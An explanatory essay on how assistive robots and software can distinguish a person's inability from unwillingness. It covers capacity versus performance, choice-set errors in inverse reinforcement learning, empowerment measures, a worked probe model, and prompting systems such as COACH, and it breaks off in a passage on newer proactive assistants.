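# How an assistive agent can test whether a person cannot do something or does not want to

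## Why can an assistant not tell "cannot" from "will not" by watching?

An assistive agent is a robot or a program that helps a person with everyday tasks. Much of its evidence comes from what the person does, how often they do it, and what they never do. The things they never do are the hardest to interpret. Suppose a household robot has shared a kitchen for a month with a person who never takes jars from a high shelf. The robot could fetch the jars, make the shelf easier to reach by lowering it or putting a sturdy step underneath, or leave things alone. Which of these would help depends on why the person never takes the jars, and the robot cannot learn the reason from a month of footage.

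*Inability* means that the person would fail, or very probably fail, if they tried. A stiff shoulder may stop their arm short of the shelf. *Unwillingness* means that the person could succeed but prefers not to act, because they do not want the result (they dislike pickles) or because it is not worth the effort (they like pickles, but not enough to stand on tiptoe). Real cases mix the two. Someone who cannot reach the shelf may also dislike pickles, and so not need help reaching them. Another person could reach the shelf but never tries because they expect to fall.

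A person's *capacity* is what they can do when asked to do it under test conditions. Their *spontaneous use* is what they do when left to choose, and *nonuse* is the gap between the two. Watching shows the robot only spontaneous use. To learn more, it needs a *probe*, an action it takes partly to learn why the person does not do something, such as holding out a jar to see whether the person accepts it.

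### What people can do and what they do

Medicine already distinguishes capacity from spontaneous use. The World Health Organization (WHO) built the distinction into its International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF), which the World Health Assembly approved in 2001. WHO's overview, *The ICF* (2024), defines capacity as what a person can do in a standardised environment, often a clinical assessment. It calls spontaneous use "performance" and defines it as what the person actually does in their usual environment. Assessors can grade both on the same scale, from 0 for no problem to 4 for a complete problem, and compare the results for the same activity.

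The WHO treats the gap between the two grades as a guide to what one might change in the person's surroundings. This works for a kitchen with a badly placed shelf, but less well for the pickle-hater, who would lift the jar down in the clinic and ignore it at home. A robot that used the gap as its guide would lower the shelf needlessly. The ICF recognises that "personal factors" influence how someone experiences disability, but it does not classify them. A gap therefore shows that something other than capacity affects what the person does, but does not identify it.

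A small study of stroke patients shows how large the gap can be. In *Clinical value of assessing motor performance in postacute stroke patients*, Flury, Massé and colleagues (2021) examined 15 people who lived at home, on average six and a half years after a stroke. In the morning, the patients took a standard test of arm function, scored from 0 to 57. They then went about their day for about five hours wearing motion sensors on the wrists, legs and trunk. The researchers counted arm activity only while a patient sat, since arms also swing in walking. Four patients reached the top score on the arm test, and patient 4 scored zero.

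| Patient | Arm test (maximum 57) | Impaired arm active, seconds per hour of sitting | Activity relative to the other arm | Patient's own rating of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 326 | 124% | 4.79 |
| 8 | 57 | 883 | 70% | 4.86 |
| 11 | 57 | 1,102 | 89% | 4.36 |
| 10 | 57 | 1,346 | 86% | 2.64 |
| 4 | 0 | 918 | 56% | 0.43 |

With the same score, patient 10 moved the impaired arm about four times as long per hour as patient 7. Patient 7's low figure is not clear evidence of nonuse, because the impaired arm moved more than the healthy one and the patient did little of anything that afternoon, with a longest walk of 62 steps. Patient 4 had no measurable arm function but more arm movement than two of the patients with perfect scores. A wrist sensor registers motion whatever its purpose, so much of that movement may have accomplished nothing. The patients' own accounts do not settle the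 question either. A rating above 4 means using the arm almost as much as before the stroke, and patient 10, who reported using it rarely, had the second-highest activity of all 15.

Flury and colleagues acknowledge that five hours on one day is a small sample, and the visit to the clinic may have made patients more active than usual. The fourfold spread also comes from only four people, so it can't be taken as an estimate for stroke patients in general. The broader pattern has better support, because in the larger walking studies that Flury and colleagues review, clinical tests explained at most 54% of the variation in how much patients walked in daily life. A doctor who sees a capable patient using an arm or a leg very little still has to find out why. One possible cause for the arm is learned nonuse, in which a patient doesn't use a limb despite being able to. Possible causes for the legs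 include fear of falling, fatigue and depression, and each needs its own treatment.

### The choice-set error

Inverse reinforcement learning is a standard method in robotics for inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, which is a score for outcomes, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward that would make it look sensible. But whether behaviour is sensible depends on what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) calls the options available to the person the choice set. The robot cannot see the choice set, so it has to assume one.

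An assistant usually assumes that the person could have done anything the machinery allows. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives an example in which this assumption leads to the wrong conclusion. A user steers a robot arm with a joystick, trying to teach it to carry a cup of coffee upright. The controls are awkward, and the user's best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. The robot compares this attempt with every possible path of the arm and finds that most of them spill less. Because it assumes the user could have chosen any of those paths, it infers that the user likes spilling coffee.

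The same error makes the robot treat every omission as a preference, and more data makes the error worse. Suppose a person who wants the jars and can reach them would take one down on one day in five, and the robot starts with even odds that the person it is watching wants them. If the robot assumes the person can reach the jars, a month without a jar moves the odds to about 800 to 1 against wanting them, and a second month moves the odds to roughly 650,000 to 1. But someone who wants the jars and cannot reach them would also take none in those two months.

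Now the robot is also unsure whether the person can reach the jars. It starts with even odds and assumes that wanting the jars and being able to reach them are independent. After enough days with the shelf untouched, it can all but rule out that the person wants the jars and can easily get them. Three possibilities remain: the person wants the jars but cannot reach them, can reach them but does not want them, or neither wants them nor can reach them. In all three cases the shelf stays untouched every day, so they remain equally likely however long the robot watches. The probability that the person wants the jars falls from a half to a third and stays there.

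Jonnavittula and Losey prove a general version of this contrast for a perfectly rational person. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates what people can do becomes completely confident in the wrong wish, while a robot that underestimates it learns nothing, because if it assumes the person had only one option, taking that option is consistent with any wish. They reasonably prefer the second kind of failure. Waiting for people to reveal their limits doesn't help much either, because people are trying to get something done and seldom show the worst they can do. In a version of the coffee example with two possible demonstrations, tilting the cup or flipping it over, the chance of seeing the flip at least once in 50 attempts is at most 29%.

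Their remedy is to compare each attempt only with similar or simpler ones, made by adding noise to the same motion or by using fewer or steadier joystick commands. Compared with those, a motion that spills three quarters of the coffee looks like an effort to keep the cup upright. The method inferred people's aims better than two alternatives did in a study of ten students, whose controls the experimenters had made harder to use. Students with a bad joystick are not very similar to people with impairments. A more basic problem in the shelf example is that the method needs an attempt to start from. A robot using it could learn a good deal from a clumsy reach for a jar, but the person in the kitchen has never reached for one.

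### What each mistake costs

If a robot wrongly concludes "will not", it withholds help, and the person goes without jars they would like to have. Their later behaviour does not correct the error, because the robot takes each further day without a jar as confirmation. The person might complain, but people who have given up on something often stop mentioning it.

If the robot wrongly concludes "cannot", it fetches jars for someone who could have reached them, which wastes time and money and may deprive the person of some practice. The same mistake can happen in rehabilitation. Some of the slowest walkers that Flury and colleagues tested were on their feet and walking for 17–20% of the recording. A programme to get them moving would have been wasted on them, although their clinic results might have suggested one.

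The robot may also judge a person's ability correctly and still help with something the person does not want. The evidence for this comes mostly from software. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a common problem with coding assistants. The assistant suggests a large block of code, the user accepts it, and the user then has to fix the part based on a wrong guess about what they intended. The team trained an assistant to fill in predictable code and stop where a real decision begins. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred it to a strong baseline. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and users deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The two assistants also differed in what they suggested, so we cannot attribute the whole preference to fewer suggestions, but unwanted help does seem to have a downside that users notice.

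The assistant therefore has no safe default. Doing nothing fails the person with the stiff shoulder, and stepping in bothers the person who dislikes pickles. If the jars held medicine, failing to help would clearly be the worse mistake, but with pickles the two mistakes are closer in seriousness.

### Empowerment and the model of ability

Some researchers try to avoid guessing what a person wants. They aim to build an assistant that increases the person's *empowerment*, roughly how much their actions can influence what happens, and lets them choose how to use that influence. On this view, it hardly matters whether the person wants pickles, because giving them more options is reason enough to lower the shelf.

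Whether it gives them more options depends on whether they could reach the old shelf. The original definition of empowerment, from 2005, measures the greatest influence a person could have across all the ways they might act, so somebody has to specify which actions are open to them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between the person's actions and later states of the world (how much knowing the action helps in predicting what follows), computed from how the person actually behaves. It needs no list of abilities and is much easier to estimate. But an action that someone never takes adds nothing to it, so the shelf contributes zero whether the person cannot reach it or does not care to.

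Myers and colleagues' assistant learns by trial and error, so it might lower the shelf and find that the person's behaviour changes. This would in effect be a probe, but the assistant doesn't consider how much its trials burden the person. The experiments used simulated humans, in a grid of movable obstacles and a cooking game, so the trials burdened no one. Myers and colleagues also concede that empowerment can conflict with what people want. For example, having a child rules out many holiday destinations, but a couple who want a child would not want an assistant to prevent it to keep those options open.

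Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the goals the person could attain. They take the probability that the person would attain each possible goal if they pursued it, square these probabilities (the exponent they suggest), add them up and take the base-2 logarithm, which gives the person's power in bits. For example, a person might want a jar moved to the table or left on the shelf. The second goal is already attained, so it counts as 1. If the person would certainly succeed in getting the jar down, their power is log₂(1 + 1), or one bit. If they would succeed half the time, it is log₂(1 + 0.25), about a third of a bit, and if they would always fail, it is zero.

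If a robot wrongly assumes the person can easily reach the jar, it calculates no gain from lowering the shelf. If it wrongly assumes they cannot reach it, it calculates a gain of one bit. The robot doesn't estimate whether the person wants the jar in either case, so the approach depends entirely on getting "cannot" right. The robot calculates these gains using a model it is given of how people behave when they pursue a goal. Heitzig and Potham warn of "convenient" but inaccurate models that lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour.

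*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes the dependence explicit. It first shows that empowerment, the older measure, can go badly wrong when it ignores goals. In one constructed case, a robot can either give a person control of seven switches that affect nothing they might care about or let them attain any of four goals. The switches score 9 bits and the goals about 3.7, so a robot that maximises empowerment picks the switches and leaves every goal out of reach.

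Measuring attainment avoids that problem, but it needs counterfactual probabilities, which describe what would happen if the person pursued a goal they may not hold. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that logs of behaviour cannot supply these probabilities, and that their guarantees apply to the actual person only as far as the robot's model of that person is accurate. They offer a weaker check that a deployed system could compute from its logs, but it needs each stretch of behaviour labelled with the goal the person was pursuing and whether they attained it. For the jars there is no behaviour to label, because the robot has never seen the person go after one.

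## What must a probe change to separate the two?

A probe is informative only if a person who cannot reach the jars would respond to it differently from a person who does not want to. Some obvious probes fail this requirement. A small model of the choice shows why, and what a useful probe has to change. The model uses invented numbers for illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real people.

### A model of one choice

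Suppose the person decides each day whether to try to take a jar down. They value having the jar at u, which is negative if they would rather not have it. They think their chance of success is q, which may differ from the true chance, p. Trying takes effort k whether they succeed or fail. The robot can offer a success bonus, b, which it gives only if the attempt succeeds. Trying is then worth q(u + b) − k to the person, and leaving the jar alone is worth zero.

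People do not always pick the better option, so the model turns this value into a probability:

log-odds of attempting = β[q(u + b) − k]

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of trying divided by the chance of not trying. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance of trying, −2.2 means about 10%, and 2.2 means about 90%. β measures how strongly the person's choice depends on the options' values. The person chooses almost at random when β is near zero and nearly always takes the better option when β is large.

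Both parts of the formula are conventional. In *The naïve utility calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues propose that people understand each other in much this way from a young age, by assuming that others weigh expected rewards against expected costs. The step from value to probability is the logit rule, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find is central to both economics and inverse reinforcement learning. The two fields arrive at the same formula but explain the randomness differently. Economists usually suppose that the person always picks the best option, partly for reasons the observer cannot see, such as a sore wrist that day. In inverse reinforcement learning, the person's choice is itself random.

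When the robot offers no bonus, the person's behaviour depends on qu − k. With enough observations, the robot can learn this value but not q, u and k separately. A low value may come from a small chance of success (q), an unwanted result (u) or a large effort (k).

### Three people who try equally often

Person A badly wants the jars but expects to succeed only one time in ten. Assume for now that A is right, so A cannot reach them. Person B could easily reach the jars but mildly dislikes pickles. Person C likes pickles and could reach the jars, but finds the stretch tiring. With β = 1, all three have log-odds of −2.2 and try on 10% of days.

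| Person | q | u | k | Tries, no probe | Tries, effort cut by 1 | Tries, success bonus of 3 | Accepts offer to do it for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cannot) | 0.1 | 8 | 3 | 10% | 23% | 13% | about 100% |
| B (does not want it) | 0.9 | −1 | 1.3 | 10% | 23% | 62% | 27% |
| C (not worth the effort) | 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 10% | 23% | 62% | 88% |

The 10% figure keeps the arithmetic visible. It also means the robot would occasionally see A try and fail, which it would never see with a person who never tries. The calculations leave out those outcomes and use only how often each person tries or accepts.

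Cutting the effort by 1 more than doubles everyone's attempts. A robot that tried this on A alone might conclude that effort had been the obstacle, but B and C would have responded in exactly the same way. Effort has the same weight in everyone's formula, so a cut moves the log-odds by β per unit for each of them. A reward for trying does the same, and a reward of 3 would lift all three to 69%. (The model's cut in effort leaves the chance of success alone. Lowering a real shelf would probably change both.)

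A probe must change something that matters more to one kind of person than to the other. A success bonus does this because people collect it only if they succeed, so it is worth more to those who expect to succeed. Each unit of bonus moves the log-odds by βq. A bonus of 3 is worth 2.7 to B and C, who expect to earn it nine times in ten, and 0.3 to A, who expects to earn it one time in ten.

If the robot offers to hand the person the jar, getting it takes neither skill nor effort. Those terms drop out of the formula, leaving βu as the log-odds of accepting. The offer separates B, who does not want the jar, from A and C, who do.

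No single probe reliably distinguishes all three. The bonus cannot separate B from C, and the offer barely separates A from C. If the robot starts with equal odds on all three and the person accepts one offer, the probability of A rises to 47% and that of C to 41%. A refusal is more informative and raises the probability of B to 86%. After an acceptance, the robot could offer the bonus once. If the person tries for it, C rises to 65%, and if they don't, A rises to 67%. Either way, the robot's best guess would still be wrong about a third of the time.

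Repeating the offer makes the test more reliable. If the robot offers the bonus on five days and treats two or more attempts as a sign that the person expects to succeed, it misjudges A 13% of the time and B or C 7% of the time. This assumes that the days are independent and the person does not tire of the game.

With many repetitions the robot could recover all the quantities. For C, the bonus of 3 raises the log-odds from −2.2 to 0.5, a change of 2.7, so q is 2.7 divided by 3, or 0.9. C accepts the offer 88% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 2, so u is 2. The effort cost is therefore 0.9 × 2 + 2.2, or 4. The same method works less well for A, who would refuse only about one offer in 3,000, so the robot would quickly learn that A wants the jar but not how much A wants it.

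### What the model takes for granted

These calculations assume that β is known and the same for everyone. Imagine a fourth person who could reach the jars (q = 0.9) and detests pickles (u = −20, k = 1.8), but whose choices are only a ninth as sensitive to value (β = 1/9). This person also tries 10% of the time, and the success bonus of 3 raises that to 13%, as it does for A. A robot that assumed β = 1 would conclude that this person could not reach the shelf.

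A reward for trying exposes the mistake, because it lifts A to 69% but the fourth person only to 13%. It does not distinguish A, B and C, but it does measure how strongly someone responds to rewards. A success bonus moves the log-odds at rate βq and an equal reward for trying moves them at rate β, so dividing the response to the bonus by the response to the reward for trying gives q, whatever β is. For A the ratio is 0.3 to 3, or 0.1, and for the fourth person it is 0.3 to 0.33, or 0.9. The method is unreliable for someone who hardly responds to either reward, because the robot is then dividing one small, noisy number by another.

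Economists face a related difficulty when they estimate beliefs from choices. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) uses a logit model to infer what people in laboratory experiments believed about the odds, based on which of two options they picked. A random slip in choosing and a random error in calculating the odds affect the choice in similar ways. The analysis can recover the beliefs if it assumes that people make no calculation errors, which is a strong assumption.

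The model also assumes that everyone values the bonus equally, but ten dollars or a word of praise will mean more to some people than to others. Taking the ratio corrects for this too, as long as both rewards are of the same kind, but it does not correct for risk aversion. A success bonus is a gamble, whereas a reward for trying is certain, so a cautious person responds less to the bonus and appears less confident of succeeding than they are. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most work in the field assumes people are neutral about risk, although they often aren't.

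Another assumption is that people place no value on doing the thing themselves. Suppose someone values a jar of pickles at 2, as C does, but values having a robot fetch it at -3. They accept the offer 27% of the time, the same as B, and the robot concludes that they don't like pickles. This could be the most damaging of the three errors for some disabled people, who may care much more about their independence than about the pickles. The model also leaves out any effect the probe itself has on what the person wants or can do.

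### Learning wishes by changing the environment

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied a general version of this problem, asking when an observer who can change a person's surroundings could work out what the person wants. The results are encouraging for inferring wants, but they assume knowledge that the robot in the kitchen does not have.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. The first concerns only how reward is measured, such as adding a constant to every reward or counting in cents instead of dollars. This does not change behaviour, so no experiment can detect it and it does not matter. The second arises when different sets of wishes lead to the same behaviour in one environment, and experiments can help resolve it. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the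 shortest route to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y on the way. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, and the agent goes to y, then y has some value too.

Their main proof assumes an experimenter with complete control over what each action does. The experimenter first finds the best and worst situations by making the agent choose between pairs of them, many pairs at a time. For every other situation, the agent then chooses between keeping it for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent switches, which gives the situation's value on a scale from worst to best. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. For 100 situations and a precision of 1%, about 21 experiments are enough.

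A robot in a kitchen has far less control than that. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only add and remove walls, in simulated mazes of 100 squares where the most valuable square is worth 10. The best single-maze method was off by more than 5 on the value of at least one square. They found it effective to choose each new maze to rule out as many remaining possibilities as they could.

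Their agent always acts perfectly, so a choice reveals which option it prefers but not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that chooses with some randomness, according to the logit rule, so how often it picks each option is evidence of how strong its preferences are. Observing the agent in a single environment is still not enough to determine its rewards. A kitchen with two states (jar up, jar down) and two actions (move it, leave it) has four unknown rewards, one for each action in each state. The agent's behaviour provides only two numbers, how often it moves the jar in each state. In general, one number per state stays undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that this holds however rich the data from that one environment.

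Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the rewards, up to an added constant, by watching behaviour in two environments. The same wishes must drive behaviour in both, and the actions must have sufficiently different effects in the two. The added constant doesn't affect u, because u is the difference in reward between having the jar and not having it, and a constant added to both cancels out.

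A version of this works for person C without a bonus or an offer. Suppose the robot knows that C's chance of success is 0.9 with an ordinary jar and 0.5 with a slippery one that takes the same effort. C tries to open the ordinary jar on 10% of days and the slippery one on about 5%, so the log-odds of trying fall from −2.2 to −3. That is a drop of 0.8 for a drop of 0.4 in the chance of success, so u is 0.8/0.4 = 2 and, as before, k is 4.

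It did need to know the two chances of success. Both theorems assume the observer knows what the person's actions can bring about. Cao and colleagues point out that an observer could learn this by counting outcomes, provided the person takes every action in every state repeatedly. But if someone never reaches for the shelf, the robot has nothing to count. The theorems therefore address what a person wants only after someone has established what the person can do.

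If the robot misjudges a person's ability, it will also misjudge their effort cost. Suppose it assumes that A, like B and C, has a 0.9 chance of success, and learns from many offers that A values the jar at 8. To explain why A so rarely tries, it has to set the effort cost at 0.9 × 8 + 2.2, or 9.4, though the true cost is 3. It therefore mistakes an inability for an extreme dislike of effort. It would expect a success bonus of 3 to make A try on 62% of days. A would actually try on only 13%, so this probe would at least reveal that something was wrong.

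### When the person's beliefs are also unknown

People act on what they believe their actions will do, and the robot doesn't know those beliefs either. Rawat and Rust explain that an observer cannot in general recover both rewards and beliefs from behaviour. Behaviour shows how much better one action seems to the person than another, but a stronger belief that an action will work can make up for a weaker wish for its result. The observer has to assume something about the rewards or the beliefs to get a unique answer.

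A common assumption is *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, which sets q equal to p in the model. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Methods that learn directly from records of what people did and what happened next often make it without stating it. It is a particular problem for an assistive robot because it rules out in advance a person who could reach the shelf but is sure they would fall.

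The alternative is to know the rewards and work out the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who can reasonably be assumed to value winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0. With the rewards fixed, where players serve reveals how they rate their chances of winning from each kind of serve. The study concluded that distorted beliefs led some of them to serve badly. A success bonus creates a similar situation in the kitchen. The robot does not know what the jar is worth to the person, but it knows the size of the bonus, so the person's response to the bonus reveals how likely they think success is.

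Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, apply the same idea to a machine that assists someone. Their program uses a person's actions in tasks with known goals to estimate what the person thinks the controls do. It then uses that estimate to infer the person's goal in a task where the goal is unknown. Twelve people tested it on a video game about landing a spacecraft. The program carried out what each player seemed to intend, even when the buttons they pressed would have done something else, and this helped them play.

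With only one known task, a belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain anything the player did, so the program needs several tasks or some other constraint. Reddy and colleagues say their method can in principle work when the goals are unknown, but that this usually makes the beliefs too difficult to learn correctly. A robot could set the person some reaching tasks with known rewards, but it would have to assume that their confidence in reaching a tin on the counter carries over to a jar on the shelf overhead.

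*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu and Schrater, 2018) estimates an agent's rewards together with its beliefs, which may be mistaken. To do this, it assumes that the agent acts rationally given its beliefs and that a limited set of parameters describes both the beliefs and the rewards. The method recovered the right values in tests on simulated foragers, but these fitted its assumptions, and real people may not.

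### Wishes and mistakes

Everything so far assumes that people act more or less sensibly on their wishes and beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is the process that turns wants into actions, including all its biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

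Three accounts perfectly predict that a person will leave a shelf of jars untouched. The person may want the jars to stay where they are and act accordingly. They may want the jars down but reliably do the opposite of what would achieve that. Or they may want nothing and leave the shelf alone because that is how they are built. Watching the person in more environments may not help, since the way they turn wants into actions can be as strange in a new kitchen as in the old one.

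Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer cannot rule out the strange accounts by preferring simpler ones. If one measures complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account, some of the strange accounts are among the simplest. Reversing both the wish and the planner, so that the person has the opposite wish but acts against it, adds almost nothing to the length. A realistic account of human biases needs far more detail. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people tend to want or what counts as acting sensibly, and that observation alone cannot supply them.

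The model of A, B and C makes such an assumption, namely that a person likes getting the bonus and becomes more willing to try when they can earn one. Without it, the robot could conclude nothing from a person's failure to respond. The assumption seems reasonable for most people. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that humans judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, which suggests that they share such assumptions. They also warn against taking this too far, since someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

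The theorem does not quantify the harm a slightly wrong assumption does. Skalse and Abate review an experimental study in which wrong models of how people choose led to large errors in the inferred wishes, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. They expect that no model of human behaviour will ever be free of error. A robot should therefore prefer conclusions that still hold when the model varies somewhat. The conclusion that A, B and C respond differently to an offer would probably hold, but an estimate that A's perceived chance is 0.1 rather than 0.2 certainly would not.

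### Other reasons for leaving something undone

A person may leave the jars alone without being unable or unwilling. They may not know the jars are there, may be following a habit, may wrongly doubt their ability, or may distrust the robot. Each of these can look like inability or unwillingness when the robot probes.

If someone does not know about the jars, taking one is not in their choice set. This is hard to probe because any offer or bonus also tells the person about the jars. Suppose someone would take a jar on 92% of days if they thought of it (q = 0.9, u = 5, k = 2), but notices the shelf only one day in nine. They also take a jar on about 10% of days. Once the robot announces a bonus of 3, they take one on 99% of days. With β = 1, the robot would calculate a perceived chance of success of about 2.5. No probability can exceed 1, so this result is a sign that the model has left something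 out. A simpler check is to mention the jars without offering anything.

A person acting from *habit* knows about the jars but no longer considers them, and goes straight to the fridge every evening as they have for years. A bonus mentioned once at breakfast might have little effect, so the robot could mistake them for A. A reward for trying would also have little effect on them, but it raises A to 69%, so using both rewards helps to tell habit from inability. A more direct check is to reward the action for a few weeks and see whether it continues afterwards.

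Misplaced self-doubt is harder to detect. Suppose a person has the same q, u and k as A, but their true chance of success is 0.9. They respond to the cut in effort, the bonus and the offer exactly as A does, because all three responses depend on what the person believes. The robot can learn that they are able only by seeing them try or by testing the skill directly, so bonuses and offers reveal this only if they lead to an attempt. The result affects what help makes sense, because someone who can do the task but doubts themselves may need only someone nearby to steady them the first time.

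Distrust of the robot can spoil several probes at once. Suppose C believes the robot will pay what it promises only one time in nine. The bonus of 3 then raises C's attempts to 13%, as it does A's. If C also finds taking food from the robot unsettling enough to lower the value of accepting by 3, C accepts the offer 27% of the time, as B does. The robot would conclude that C can't reach the jars and doesn't want them, and both conclusions would be wrong. It could check by asking someone C trusts to hold out the jar instead.

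## What does offering an option show?

If there are pickles on the top shelf, a robot can tell the person they are there, invite the person to take a jar down, or offer to fetch one. People call each of these an offer, but the person's answer means something different in each case.

| Offer | What a yes supports | What a no leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "There are pickles on the top shelf." | The person did not know, or had forgotten | Everything except not knowing |
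| "Would you like to take a jar down?" | They want the jar and think they can get it | Inability, self-doubt, too much effort, not wanting the jar |
| "Shall I get you a jar?" | They want the jar | Not wanting the jar, wanting to get it alone, distrust of the robot, dislike of being helped |

If the agent only mentions the jars, the person accepts the offer by going and taking one. If they do so that same evening, after leaving the shelf alone for a month, they probably didn't know the jars were there.

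When the robot invites someone to do a task, that person still needs the skill and has to make the effort, so a refusal is about as ambiguous as leaving the shelf untouched. An acceptance is more useful because it leads to an attempt, and the robot can see whether the person succeeds. Someone who doubted they could reach the jars may turn out to be able to. The robot has to wait for the attempt, because "yes, later" shows very little.

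Someone who accepts a jar from the robot probably wants it, but may also be able to reach it. In the model, Person C can reach the shelf and still accepts 88% of the time. A robot that took acceptance as proof of inability would fetch jars for nearly everyone who wants one, including people who can reach it themselves.

Refusals of this offer are harder to interpret. In *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026), one writer felt that "my territory was invaded" when a program suggested themes, but liked its suggestions for phrasing. The writer wanted to keep one part of the work but did not object to help in general. A robot could look for the same pattern by varying what it offers. If the person refuses the jar but lets the robot steady the step stool, they probably want the pickles but prefer to get them themselves. A wish for independence does not explain every refusal,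 though. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) surveyed students about AI tutors that step in unasked and found no clear link between concerns about autonomy and willingness to accept one.

### From least to most help

Occupational therapists and behaviour analysts (who teach skills by arranging cues and rewards) often use *graded prompting*, a series of offers that goes from least to most help. The therapist first waits to see whether the person starts the task alone. If not, the therapist gives a general reminder, then a specific instruction, then a demonstration, and finally guides the person's hand, pausing after each step. The level of help at which the person acts is evidence of why they had not started. Someone who washes their hands after a reminder knew how to do it and had lost track, while someone who starts only after a demonstration may have forgotten how.

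This reasoning works if the person wants to finish the task. Someone who would rather not wash their hands may ignore the reminder, the instruction and the demonstration, and so look the same as someone who cannot follow them. More help also puts more pressure on the person, so someone who acts at a high level of help may be giving in to that pressure.

COACH, a system for people with dementia, automated this kind of prompting for handwashing. A camera above the sink tracked the person's hands and the towel. From these movements, the program estimated which step the person had reached, whether they were aware of what they were doing, which level of prompt they responded to, and how severe their dementia was. It used a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when the true situation is uncertain. The program could wait, give a brief spoken prompt, give a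 more specific one, add a video demonstration, or call a caregiver. Its scoring penalized more specific prompts more heavily because they can make people feel less independent.

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of COACH with six residents of a Toronto care home, aged 73 to 92. Each resident washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks. A caregiver prompted them as usual for the first two weeks, COACH prompted them for the next two, and then the researchers repeated both phases. While COACH was running, the caregiver left the room and came back only if the program called or the resident seemed to need someone.

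The five residents with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.9 of the five steps without human help when COACH was on, compared with 4.4 when it was off. The caregiver had to step in 0.6 times per wash instead of 1.7. The sixth resident, whose dementia was severe, completed more steps alone but needed the caregiver just as often.

The prompts explain only part of this improvement. COACH gave 299 prompts, about half of them when the resident had made no mistake. Residents ignored 253 and completed 30 steps in response to the rest. The five residents with moderate dementia completed roughly 45 more steps without human help in the COACH phases than in the others, but only about 25 of their steps followed a prompt. Mihailidis and colleagues credit the device, because performance fell when they removed it and recovered when they brought it back. But the caregiver returned each time they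 removed the device, and a caregiver who prompts freely will sometimes prompt a step that the person was about to do. So some residents may have been more able all along than their usual care suggested.

One woman regularly skipped the soap. In one wash, COACH gave her a brief prompt and then a video, and she responded to neither. After about 70 seconds it called the caregiver, who pointed to the soap, and the woman used it. She also responded to spoken prompts from a human, so she could evidently use soap and follow an instruction, even though graded prompting would class her as needing the highest level of help. COACH had no variable for whether a person wanted to do a step or minded who was asking, so it could only treat her as unresponsive. Similarly, the researchers gave the same lowest score for refusing a step and for not attempting it.

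Later systems made the prompts more specific. In *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems*, Grześ, Hoey and colleagues (2012) assigned a separate prompt to each ability that a step requires. To open a box of tea bags, for example, a person has to recall what is in it and see that it opens. If they fail to recognise the cup, the system might shine a light on it. A prompt that works therefore suggests which ability was missing. But in the model, a person with all the necessary abilities always completes the step, so the system would infer a lost ability when someone just didn't feel like tea. The team tested the handwashing version with an actor. *Affect Control Processes* (2013) proposed fitting prompts to a person's sense of identity, but demonstrated this only in simulation. Such prompts might have helped the woman who ignored the machine. *The tool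 in the brain* describes related projects for toothbrushing and making tea.

### What newer assistants learn from a refusal

Many recent assistants use large language models and make offers to people at work without being asked. In the 2026 studies that report a rate, people accepted between about a third and two thirds of these offers, depending heavily on when the assistant made them.

Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, had 32 people answer general-knowledge questions while a program monitored their skin conductance and mouse movements. People accepted 68% of the program's offers of an explanation when they seemed to be struggling, compared with 44% of offers made at random and 39% of those deliberately mistimed. Acceptance therefore seems to be some evidence of difficulty, but people used very different thresholds. Some accepted help only when they were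 less than 50% sure of an answer, while one accepted it even when certain, because there was no downside. Seven mentioned curiosity. Liu and colleagues also asked after every question whether the person had needed help. After fetching a jar, a household robot could likewise ask "Could you have got it yourself?" as well as "Did you want it?"

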